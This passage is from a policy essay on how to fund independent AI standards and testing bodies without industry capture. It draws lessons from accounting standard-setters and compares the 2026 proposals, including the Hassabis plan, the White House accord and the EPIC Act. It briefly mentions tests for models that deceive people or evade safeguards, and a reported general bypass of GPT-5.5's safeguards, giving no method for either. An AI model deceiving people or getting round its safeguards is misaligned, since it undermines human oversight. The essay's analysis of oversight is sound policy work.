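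Volcker replied to the senators on 14 February 2002 that Enron had eventually agreed to give half of what the trustees requested, which would be $250,000, and had asked for an invoice. The trustees sent one, but Enron never paid. He argued that the funding was too widely spread for any company to matter much. About 150 companies had contributed, and roughly a third of the money came from the United States, a third from Europe and a third from elsewhere. More than 30 central banks and international institutions had together given over $1 million. This is a good answer to the worry about one donor, but a weaker one where most donors want the same thing, as American companies did over stock options.

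The foundation's second defence, reported in Accountancy Age's *IASB says it is independent of corporate influence* (2002), was that the trustees raised the money and other people wrote the standards. But the trustees also chose those people. *Statement of Paul A. Volcker* (Volcker, 2001) had listed both financing the effort and appointing the board's members among the trustees' duties. A trustee worried about donors could not dictate a standard, but could favour candidates the donors would find agreeable.

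The trustees had not asked donors whether they would agree to be named. When the trustees decided to publish the list of donors, five companies refused, and Volcker said he could do nothing about it, according to Accountancy Age's *IASB fails to name all donors*. The trustees could have avoided this by making publication a condition of every gift. David Cairns, a former head of the body that preceded the IASB, said they had published such a list until the mid to late 1990s and should have kept doing so.

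Accountancy Age first reported that corporate donors had supplied nearly two thirds of the $18 million raised for 2001, then that corporate backers had given about $6 million, or one third. The two figures are consistent if the first includes the five largest accounting firms and the $5 million they pledged was a yearly sum, since the companies and firms would then have given $11 million, or 61 percent. Volcker's testimony supports this reading. He said the firms paid about a third of costs of roughly $15 million a year, or about $5 million.

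### How section 109 works

Paul Sarbanes, the committee's chairman, asked Volcker whether an automatic levy might replace the "tin cup" of donations. Volcker found fundraising distasteful and was open to a charge on listed companies, but saw no enthusiasm for it among companies or stock exchanges. Tweedie described how Britain's accounting board, which he had chaired for ten years, was funded. The government, the accountancy institutes and the City of London each paid a third, and part of the City's share came from a small levy on stock exchange listing fees. Tweedie had clashed repeatedly with the finance minister, Gordon Brown, but Brown never threatened to withdraw the government's share.

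Five months later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 109 (now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code) created the accounting support fee. Only a standard-setter recognised by the SEC can benefit from the fee, and in April 2003 the SEC concluded that FASB and its foundation qualified.

Each year the standard-setter draws up a budget and approves it through its own procedures, at least a month before the financial year begins. The SEC reviews the fee, as it did in its *Order Regarding Review of FASB Accounting Support Fee for 2019* (2019), and the fee may not exceed the expenses in the budget. Congress gave the SEC more control over the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that the same Act created and that a similar fee supports. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's whole budget, but for FASB it has only the power to review the fee.

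A collection agent bills the "issuers", the companies whose securities the public can trade, and they have a legal duty to pay. Each company's share depends on its market capitalisation, the total value of its shares:

company's fee = total fee × (company's average monthly market capitalisation ÷ the combined figure for all the companies charged)

The averages cover the twelve months before the budget year, and the rules may treat classes of company differently. Suppose the total fee is $25 million and the companies charged are worth $15 trillion together. A company worth $60 billion has 0.4 percent of that value, so it owes $100,000. The trustees asked Enron to donate the same amount each year, but this company can't negotiate the fee, refuse to pay it or seek access in return.

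The formula also addresses the free-rider problem Ruder raised. He had wanted both companies and investors to pay. Congress charged only companies, but the investors who own their shares bear the cost roughly in proportion to their holdings.

Congress made the whole budget payable from the fee, so the standard-setter does not need voluntary gifts, though the law does not ban them by name. The standard-setter may still earn other income, such as from selling publications, if the SEC judges that the source does not endanger its "actual and perceived independence". A donation from a company unhappy with a pending rule would be hard to defend under that test. A NIST foundation's charter could apply the same test to gifts, even if Congress never funded the foundation through a fee.

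### The international board's mixed funding

The IASB could not copy section 109, because no government can tax companies in every country that uses the IASB's standards. It had hoped to fund itself in the long run by selling publications, as FASB partly did. But the European Union then decided to write the standards into its law, and objected to companies having to pay to read them.

Funding remained a problem for years. While the SEC was considering whether to let American companies use international standards too, CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the trustees were still debating how to pay for the work. The foundation later asked countries to contribute roughly in line with the size of their economies. Some raise their share through levies on listed companies, which come close to a compulsory fee, but the foundation can't make anyone pay. It still relies partly on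 voluntary contributions, including from the large accounting firms.

### Lobbying after the fee

The fee did nothing to stop private interests from asking Congress to press FASB when the board would not yield, a tactic Sarbanes had described at the hearing.

The clearest comparison is the second fight over stock options, which began when FASB returned to the subject after the fee was in place. Business again asked Congress to block the change, and in July 2004 the House passed a bill that would have sharply limited the new rule. After that year's election, opponents were confident that Congress would enact the limits, as The CFO's *Accounting* reported, but the Senate did not act. FASB issued the rule in December 2004, and it took effect the next year.

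FASB failed to make companies count stock options as an expense while it depended on donors, and succeeded after a compulsory fee replaced the donations. The fee probably helped by removing the risk that the rule's opponents would stop paying in the middle of the dispute. But the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom had also discredited the old treatment, and many companies had already begun to count options as an expense, so it is impossible to tell from this one case how much the fee helped.

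The pressure in 2009 over how banks valued their assets had a different outcome. FASB's rules required banks to report many of their securities at fair value, roughly the price they could sell them for. When the market for mortgage securities froze in 2008, prices collapsed and banks had to report heavy losses. They argued that the few remaining sales were distress sales, at prices that understated what the securities would eventually pay. In October 2008 Congress ordered the SEC to study the rule. The SEC found that the rule had played no meaningful role in that year's bank failures and recommended keeping it.

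On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules quickly or Congress would do it for him. The board published proposals within a week, allowed about two weeks for comment, and voted on 2 April. The changes gave banks more freedom to use their own estimates in markets where trading had fallen sharply. They also let banks keep part of their losses on debt securities out of earnings, a change that passed by three votes to two.

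Whether this was capture depends on what the public interest required, and accountants disagreed about that. A price from a handful of forced sales may well be poor evidence of value. But Walter Schuetze, a former chief accountant of the SEC, had told the Senate in 2002 that when savings and loan associations could report their assets at original cost, insolvent lenders looked healthy, stayed open and lost far more. The timetable is stronger evidence of pressure than the content of the rules, because a board that normally took years to change a standard took three weeks after a threat from legislators.

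The IASB had given way even faster than the FASB. In October 2008, under pressure from the European Union, it let banks move some assets out of fair-value accounting without public consultation. European banks had already won exemptions from the same standard, IAS 39, in 2004. Both boards yielded to legislators within six months of each other, although the FASB had a compulsory fee and the IASB still took contributions.

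A rule against company gifts to a NIST foundation would likewise keep companies from influencing the tests by withholding donations, but they could still apply pressure through Congress. That pressure may matter more for AI testing than it did for accounting, because federal employees run the government's AI tests, whereas FASB is a private body.

### Dependence on the government

Some critics of compulsory fees argue that they replace dependence on donors with dependence on the government. Senator Phil Gramm, the committee's senior Republican, wanted FASB to be independent of the government too, and called government influence one of the most corrosive influences he could imagine. He recalled telling Levitt that if an SEC chairman had the FASB chairman's home telephone number, there was probably a problem.

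The SEC reviews FASB's fee every year, could withdraw the recognition on which the fee depends, and keeps the power to write accounting rules itself. Most of this power is older than the fee, and Levitt helped push the board to back down in the 1990s, before the fee existed. Section 109 added a yearly occasion for the SEC to ask FASB about money.

Congress tried to keep the fee out of its budget fights by declaring that it was not public money and that the standard-setter did not need appropriations. The White House budget office nevertheless decided that automatic spending cuts under a 2011 law applied to the fee. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the audit regulator, the PCAOB, ended its fee and moved its work to the SEC. The board survived because the provision was removed in the Senate. Congress can end a fee it created in a single vote, whereas a foundation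 with 150 donors rarely loses them all at once.

Roderick Hills, another former SEC chairman, suggested reducing both kinds of dependence through either a permanent surcharge on audit fees or SEC filings, or an endowment to which the accounting profession, industry and the federal government might each give a third. Unlike gifts or a fee, an endowment doesn't require anyone's consent each year, but it has to be large. The international board's budget in 2001 was $18 million. To provide that much each year by spending a cautious 4 percent of its capital, a foundation would need $450 million at the outset.

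Dependence on Congress is a smaller objection for NIST than for FASB, because NIST already depends on yearly appropriations. The harder problem is defining who must pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley fee applied to companies that were already registered with the SEC and whose market value was public. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation and a model for some of the 2026 AI proposals, likewise charges firms that must join it to do business with the public. A fee on AI developers would need a legal definition of "AI developer" and a measure of size that also works for private companies with no share price.

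## Choosing who pays for AI standards: the 2026 proposals compared

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body that would score AI models on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Any company whose models cleared certain thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab" and be covered by the testing regime. He expected industry to pay for most of the body's work. By the end of September the White House had reviewed a similar design, OpenAI had said it was developing one with Anthropic and Google, and six companies had signed an accord with President Trump under which each hires its own auditor.

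### The Hassabis plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. He wrote that its funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because it would have to recruit first-rate engineers and buy the computing power for large-scale tests. The federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

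Testing would at first be voluntary, with labs sharing models up to 30 days before release. The body, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs, would check each model for dangerous hacking and biology abilities, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to deploy a frontier model in the United States. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) opens with this power.

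The labs would have the most influence at the start. Hassabis expects the body to consult them on its first tests and only later to have enough expertise to write tests they have never seen. In those early years the same few companies would pay for the body, advise on its tests and choose whether to submit their models. He does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to be mandatory. The companies would have differing interests in that decision, since a leading company with a strong safety team might welcome mandatory tests that slow its rivals.

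He also does not say whether the industry's money would come as gifts, dues or a fee. If only companies labeled "Frontier Lab" paid, the body would decide who funds it each time it revised its benchmarks, which he suggests doing perhaps quarterly. Lowering a threshold would add a contributor, and a company that fell behind would drop off the list. That would make income hard to predict and give the staff a financial interest in where the thresholds are set. Congress could avoid the problem by basing the fee on another measure, such as spending on computing power.

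The plan was popular with the companies it would cover. *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised it, along with several investors. Their support suggests that the companies would join, which a voluntary body needs. It is little evidence of how strict the tests would be, because the plan doesn't set the pass marks. Hassabis had already discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and competing labs, and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

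### How FINRA works

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the American public to join FINRA. Members pay fees that depend mainly on their revenue, trading and number of registered staff. FINRA writes rules for them, examines their books, and can fine or expel them. It is a private body overseen by the SEC, which must approve most changes to its rules, inspects it, and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished.

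Member firms elect some of the industry governors on FINRA's board, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber the industry governors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn that this majority protects less than it appears to. They describe a "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from public priorities. Vinh Nguyen has worked on AI at the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi at NIST.

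FINRA is independent of any one firm largely because brokers are legally required to join. A broker that dislikes a rule can't stop paying without leaving the business, and it can't hire a more lenient examiner. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI evaluation to credit rating. The comparison fits an arrangement in which each developer hires its own evaluator. It fits the Hassabis plan less well, because the labs would have only one body to go to. The labs could still use that body's budget to put pressure on it, as donors to accounting standard-setters did.

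### Where the comparison with FINRA breaks down

FINRA has around 3,000 member firms, while only six companies signed the September accord. If those six shared a standards body's costs equally, each would supply 17 percent of the body's income. Volcker could plausibly tell senators that no single donor mattered to the international accounting board, but the head of a body with six funders could not. During the voluntary phase, a company that left could also withdraw its models, so the body would have less money and fewer models to test.

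Some developers covered by the thresholds might never pay. Hassabis wants the framework to cover frontier models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and run. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a model that rivalled more expensive American systems. An American body would struggle to collect fees from Moonshot, so its US competitors would have to pay for testing its models, if anyone did.

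Measurement is a harder problem. A FINRA examiner can check whether a broker holds enough capital, because the rules define capital and the firm's books record it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that AI evaluation has no settled science behind it. Benchmarks saturate when the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Evaluators often report scores without saying how uncertain they are, and a certificate becomes outdated when the developer updates the system. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day, and admitting that early results are provisional. Industry funding is riskier in such a field because evaluators have to use judgement when the evidence is inconclusive, and the people best placed to advise them mostly work for the companies providing the money.

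FINRA's findings also have no military value, whereas a body that tests every leading lab's unreleased models for hacking skill would hold information that foreign spies want, and would have to keep some of its results secret. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the intelligence agencies take over, the body becomes their subsidiary without the protections that surround them, and that if they stay away, nobody examines abilities with security implications. They propose three levels of disclosure, with public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearances would use the government's knowledge of threats to improve the tests, but officials would not write them. Secrecy makes the funding question more pressing, because outsiders who see only a rating cannot judge whether a paying company was tested leniently.

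The last weak point is the supervisor. The SEC oversees brokers because its job is to protect investors, but it has no comparable expertise in biological weapons. It is also less independent than it once was. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A self-regulatory body supervised by such an agency would still face political pressure, even if its funders had no power over it.

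Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would rather copy the accounting boards, with a private standard-setter and outside auditors who check that each lab follows its standards. He cites the international accounting board as proof that this model works, saying that it was separated in 2001 from the industry that funded it. The industry did lose its seats when board members left their employers, but the trustees still relied on company donations, which left the industry with influence over the budget.

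### What the White House considered and what it signed

In July the White House was reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-like regulator that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The regulator would have reported to the SEC, according to people familiar with the plan quoted in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. Officials hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies annoyed by the government's improvised restrictions. In June, Anthropic had temporarily disabled two of its models because of export controls, and OpenAI had changed a release at the government's request.

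The plan left open how the regulator would be funded and what the SEC would do with AI companies, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no publicly traded shares. By mid-September Gadinis was describing the Treasury version as a body reporting to a Treasury official. Whichever account is right, a regulator under the Treasury secretary would be closer to the president than one under a five-member commission, and its funders could take complaints to the president more directly.

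OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The announcement came three and a half months before the launch date Hassabis had hoped for. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that there was no consensus on how to proceed, and gave no budget or formula for sharing the cost. OpenAI was also asking for legislation. Six days before the announcement, its head of global affairs had called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A law of that kind could create a duty to join the standards body, like the one FINRA relies on.

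On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is part of SpaceX. It sets out four steps, and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the main ones. Each company adopts "robust internal controls" on its models, works with an independent external auditor who assesses those controls, and has a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. The signatories left open turning these steps into law later. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce them.

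Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That would be a real safeguard, because rivals have the skill and the motive to find one another's mistakes. But all the steps the White House later set dates for take place inside a single company or between that company and an auditor it pays.

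The president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October on a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the signatories, who agreed to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they plan to introduce technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. The controls include ones that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and minimum internal standards for them must be in place by 31 January 2027. The promise on the boards is softer. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes it as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee review compliance by the end of January.

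Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies must also hire auditors a month before the standards the auditors will check are due, and a board committee could hold its January meeting before any auditor had reported. Because the companies set those standards themselves, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own rules without asking whether the rules were any good, which is why Gadinis wants an outside body to write them.

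Under the accord, the inspected company picks and pays its own inspector, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Some companies will doubtless hire demanding auditors, since a credible report helps when they are selling shares or defending a lawsuit, but others can hire cheaper ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". The natural next steps would be to have outsiders set the standard and assign the auditors. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

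### The charge of a cartel

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a Cohere blog post of September 2026, the Canadian AI company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepted the need for guardrails but disputed who should write them. The Straits Times reported that he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He also objected to leaving safety to "a small group of companies in Silicon Valley", according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

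Gomez competes with these labs, so his motives need the same scrutiny as theirs. The Hassabis plan addresses his concern about cost by exempting companies whose models fall below the thresholds. It also lets any company earn the "Frontier Lab" designation by building a strong enough model, and reserves places on the board for open-source representatives. These concessions do less to protect smaller companies' sales. Hassabis expects the designation to carry "significant prestige", and a bank or ministry choosing a supplier may treat it as a mark of quality. Exempt companies could then lose customers to companies that had passed the tests.

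*An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) replied to talk of a cartel that Zuckerberg wanted no part of one and that technology executives are too competitive to sustain it. Rivalry over customers does make it hard to fix prices, but it has not stopped the same companies from cooperating where their interests agree. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. They would also share an interest in standards that set lenient tests for themselves and demanding paperwork for newcomers.

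The problem is most serious for a coordinated slowdown, because antitrust lawyers ordinarily see an agreement among competitors to hold back their products as a restriction of output, whatever the reason given. Such an agreement is a real possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. American courts have protected some self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it closely. A private body without such a supervisor could not count on that protection. If the public wants a standards body that can slow the industry down, an accountable government official will probably have to make the decision, using evidence the body supplies.

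Gomez's complaint about participation is easier to address than his complaint about motive. A standards body could let companies outside the leading group comment on draft tests, publish its reasons for each threshold, and charge smaller members little or nothing. These measures would not prove that the large companies had acted in the public interest, but they would give competitors the information to challenge a rule that favoured the large companies.

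### Keeping company money away from the specifications

Nguyen and colleagues propose separating three functions, each with its own structure and finances. This would let the industry pay for a great deal while keeping it away from the most sensitive decisions.

The first is writing specifications, the documents that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for this work, and "no dollar generated by an AI company should influence" it. The second is infrastructure, the shared equipment and software that let evaluators run comparable tests. Developers would pay for this, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that runs AI benchmarks. The third is evaluation itself, which would go to institutions with a record of serving the public. One suggested pairing is RAND, a research institution with experience of classified work, and a civil-liberties group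 such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

It makes sense for developers to pay for testing tools and the public to pay for writing specifications, because others can recheck test results but not pass marks. A developer that paid for a flawed tool would risk exposure. Writing specifications most needs protection, and it is also the easiest part for the public to fund because it costs little compared with running large models.

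The boundary would not keep out all company influence. Shared equipment determines what evaluators can measure conveniently, so companies that chose which tools to buy would also influence what gets tested. Someone without a stake needs to choose the equipment, even if companies buy it. The proposal also doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators, whose salaries and computing bills could be the largest cost. And there is less neutral money than it appears, since some philanthropists who give to AI safety also hold shares in AI companies.

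Taken literally, the ban would rule out even the compulsory fee that funds American accounting standards. That seems too strict, since the board funded by the fee has issued rules that the companies paying it fought. But thousands of listed companies share that fee, while only half a dozen developers would share an AI version. That is a reason to fund the specifications from taxes, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, at least until more companies have to pay the fee.

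The proposal adds a condition for industry money. Developers would commit funding for several years and, in the same agreement, promise access to their models, including unreleased models they use internally. A company could not quietly withdraw one while continuing to provide the other. At present, companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Suppose six companies each owed $20 million a year to a testing fund. If each paid three years' money upfront, a company that objected to a test result in the first spring could still cause problems, but the evaluators would have almost three years to replace its money.

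### Who assigns the auditors

The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal that would close one of the accord's gaps. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Fees from participating companies would pay for the audits. As in the Gujarat experiment, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor no extra work.

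Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh slightly overstate the need for their proposal when they write that safety claims still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. NIST's centre also tests models, and Gadinis cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a general way around the model's safeguards and published the result. But these tests depend on the companies' consent, and neither body accredits private auditors.

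The proposal's weakness is that the fee is opt-in, and the developers most worried about a strict auditor have the most reason to stay out. A court order compelled the plants in Gujarat, and AI developers would need a similar push to join the clearinghouse, such as a government contract that requires an audit from an assigned firm. The accord's signatories could also volunteer, since they have already promised to hire auditors by the end of December. But once they have chosen their own, they will have little wish to replace a firm they know with one drawn from a list.

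Federal control also risks political interference. Garcia and Siegel Singh accept that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so they propose that agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing the audits themselves. This partly shields the findings from politics, but an official could still help or punish a company by choosing its auditor. A lottery among qualified auditors would remove most of that discretion.

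### Industry money already at work

The Frontier Model Forum runs the AI Safety Fund, which predates all of these plans. The fund opened in 2023 with a little over $10 million from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, to pay outside researchers for work on the safety of advanced models. That was about as much as Congress allowed NIST's AI Safety Institute for fiscal 2024, but very little for companies that spend billions on computing power.

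The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, first ran the fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends the same arrangement for a new fund that would pay independent assessors of AI systems. An outside administrator makes it harder for a donor to direct a grant and eases antitrust worries about competitors pooling their money. The plan would also set conditions for assessors, such as a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and good internal security, and keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology.

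With such a pool, an assessor doesn't know which company's money it is spending, which matters if it might hope for more, but it still knows that all the money comes from the industry. The companies may also influence what the fund supports, since the plan has them draft the eligibility rules alongside academics and nonprofits. An administrator working under contract protects less against the sponsors' influence than one protected by statute, because the sponsors can end the contract. Meridian's role at the AI Safety Fund was only the initial arrangement.

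OpenAI has gone further and helped to found a body that will write specifications. The Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, aims to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. This could be useful, because buyers will be able to compare results from assessors who share criteria. But it also makes a developer a founder of a body doing the work that Nguyen and colleagues would keep free of industry money. Anyone who adopts Appia's criteria in a contract or a law should first find out who paid for and drafted each one.

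### Five ways to pay

Pooling governs how a body hands money out, so it works with any source of income. The other four options differ mainly in who can refuse to pay. Gifts and voluntary dues are the easiest to collect in 2026 because they need no new tax or fee from Congress, but they are also the easiest for contributors to stop. A compulsory fee is harder to refuse but requires a statute.

A sensible sequence would therefore start with tax money for the specifications and prepaid, pooled industry money for equipment and testing, then move to a fee once a law defined who owed it. The foundation that the EPIC Act would create for NIST could collect the industry's share in the meantime, if its rules kept donors out of decisions about what to test. The danger is that the temporary arrangement would stay in place, because companies used to paying voluntarily, and to the influence that brings,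 have little reason to lobby for a mandatory fee.

| Source of money | Likely size | Speed | Threat of withdrawal | Who could steer the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Small so far: up to $10 million for NIST's AI centre in fiscal 2024 | Slow; Congress decides a year or more ahead | Congress can cut the budget each year; companies can't withhold it directly | The White House and Congress, and companies that lobby them |
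| Foundation gifts | Uncertain; $21 million in 13 years for the FDA's foundation, $2.2 billion in 29 for the CDC's | Years to set up, then quick | High; a donor can decline to give again | Donors, through the projects they agree to fund |
| Member dues | Potentially large if the leading labs agree | Quick if voluntary; FINRA's version needs a law | High while members may leave, low once the law makes them join | Members, through board seats and advice on tests |
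| Compulsory fee | As large as the approved budget | Slow to create, then dependable | Payers can't refuse; Congress can abolish the fee | The agency that reviews it, and companies through Congress |
| Pooled fund | Depends on its source; just over $10 million for the AI Safety Fund at its start | Quick if companies volunteer | Low for each evaluator, but high for the whole pool if payment is voluntary | The administrator who picks evaluators, and whoever writes the eligibility rules |

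## Writing the charter and appointing the board

Congress would have to write a foundation's charter before the foundation could collect developers' money for NIST. The main draft is the U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, or EPIC Act, which would create a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement).

### Where the bill stands

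Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the bill as S. 1235 on 1 April 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' version (2025), H.R. 2582, has the same terms and the backing of four members of each party. An earlier attempt had failed, as the headline of FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate* indicates. The bill's official record from the Government Publishing Office (2025), updated in January 2026, lists no action on either version after referral to committee on the first day. In June 2026 the House science committee, which holds the House version, approved ten other AI bills but not H.R. 2582. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

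Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the House sponsors, has since written two texts that would put CAISI into law, and neither would create a foundation. The House Science Committee approved the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The chairman, Brian Babin, told the committee that the right figure might be higher still.

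The second is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years and let the centre's director charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors the centre licenses. It also offers a way to define who pays, a question the accounting fee left open. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Both measures can be applied to a company with no share price. The fees could not exceed the centre's costs, and the director could spend them without an appropriation from Congress.

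If Congress enacted the fee, a NIST foundation would have far less reason to ask developers for gifts and could concentrate on philanthropies. If Congress passed the EPIC Act without the fee, developers would be the obvious donors to ask.

### Mission, activities and start-up money

Under the EPIC Act, the foundation would support NIST's work on measurement and standards in ways that enhance the country's "economic security and prosperity". It would also bring researchers, companies and philanthropies together to speed up standards and the commercialisation of new technologies. The mission does not mention AI or protection of the public. This would matter to anyone who later suspected capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test begins with what the public interest required. A board that funded only tests that helped developers sell their products could defend every choice by citing the mission.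 Adding a sentence on measuring risks to the public would give an auditor a standard for judging those choices.

The foundation's permitted activities include paying for research on benchmarks, better laboratories at NIST and work in international standards bodies. It could also support NIST's guest researchers with stipends, housing, health insurance and awards for outstanding performance, and do anything else it considers necessary for its mission. It must convene people from universities, nonprofits and the private sector to develop its activities, which gives developers a legal basis for helping to set its agenda. Within a year it must tell Congress how it will take public comments on its priorities, but it has no duty to publish what companies asked for.

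The bill contains one useful safeguard to keep the foundation and the agency separate. Nobody at the foundation or in its programmes may exercise administrative control over a federal employee.

The foundation would have little start-up money. NIST's director may transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to it, from funds that Congress authorises for NIST anyway. The EPIC Act uses the same range that Congress set for the Reagan-Udall Foundation in 2007 and raised in 2022. The foundation's first strategic plan must show how it will become financially self-sustaining within five years. The transfers do not stop at that point, but the target pushes staff to seek large donors early, before the foundation has a record that would attract philanthropies.

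The bill also lacks the agricultural foundation's safeguard against budget cuts that offset private gifts. It requires only a description of how the foundation will complement NIST's investments without duplicating them.

### The eleven seats

The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the eleven voting members of the first board. The Secretary would have to "seek to enter into an agreement" with the National Academies for a list of candidates and then appoint from that list "if applicable". If they reached no agreement, the Secretary could choose members without a list, after consulting the Academies. NIST's director would sit on the board without a vote. Commerce Department employees could not hold voting seats, but this ban would not cover officials from the White House or other departments.

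The bill neither reserves board seats for industry nor limits how many it can hold. The board must reflect "a broad cross-section of stakeholders", and the bill names six groups: academia, private companies, technical standards bodies, investors, philanthropies and other nonprofits. The Secretary could give one seat to each of the other five groups and the remaining six of the eleven to companies. The investor might well hold shares in AI developers, and the member from a standards body might work for one. The Secretary could also lawfully appoint a board with only one industry member. The bill therefore leaves the balance between industry and everyone else to whichever Secretary makes the first appointments.

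The first appointments would have a lasting effect, because the board fills its own vacancies afterwards. A new member must be able to represent the same area "or entity" as the departing one. On a plain reading, a company whose employee represented it on the board could expect another of its employees to take over the seat. Deleting "or entity" would remove that risk.

The terms are also badly staggered. Half of the first members would serve four and a half years and half would serve five, which is impossible with eleven members. Nearly the whole board would leave within six months, after choosing all its successors, at about the time the foundation was supposed to be relying on donations. Replacing a third of the members every two years would be safer.

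The law that established FNIH divided the first board appointments among more people. The appointing group included the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees in both chambers of Congress, along with the heads of NIH and the FDA, so no single official or party could fill the board alone. The group chose from a National Academies list. Using the same method for a NIST foundation would make it harder for one administration, or one industry with allies in that administration, to shape the first board.

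### The dispute over the FDA's foundation

Congress created the Reagan-Udall Foundation in September 2007 to help the FDA improve the science it uses to judge products. The law reserved four of the fourteen appointed board seats for the drug, device, food, cosmetics and biotechnology industries, all of which the FDA regulates. The heads of four health agencies made the appointments, and trade associations were among the groups that could nominate candidates.

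Rosa DeLauro, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee that writes the FDA's budget, objected to the board's industry ties. For several years Congress barred the FDA from giving the foundation its start-up money. The law had reserved board seats for industry, so stricter vetting of candidates would not have satisfied a critic who thought regulated companies should have no seats. Congress later let the board grow but capped industry's share of the voting seats at 30 percent.

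DeLauro's power over the budget was the only outside check that worked on the board at that stage, and it worked because the foundation needed public money. Her suspicion may have been excessive, since industry held only four of the fourteen seats and the foundation lost years over a small sum. Appropriators could also block a transfer to a NIST foundation in protest at industry influence, but that foundation would have richer prospective donors and could make up the loss by asking developers for more. A fixed limit on industry seats, written into the charter from the start, would be an easier way to settle the argument.

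### Recusal, disclosure and audit in four charters

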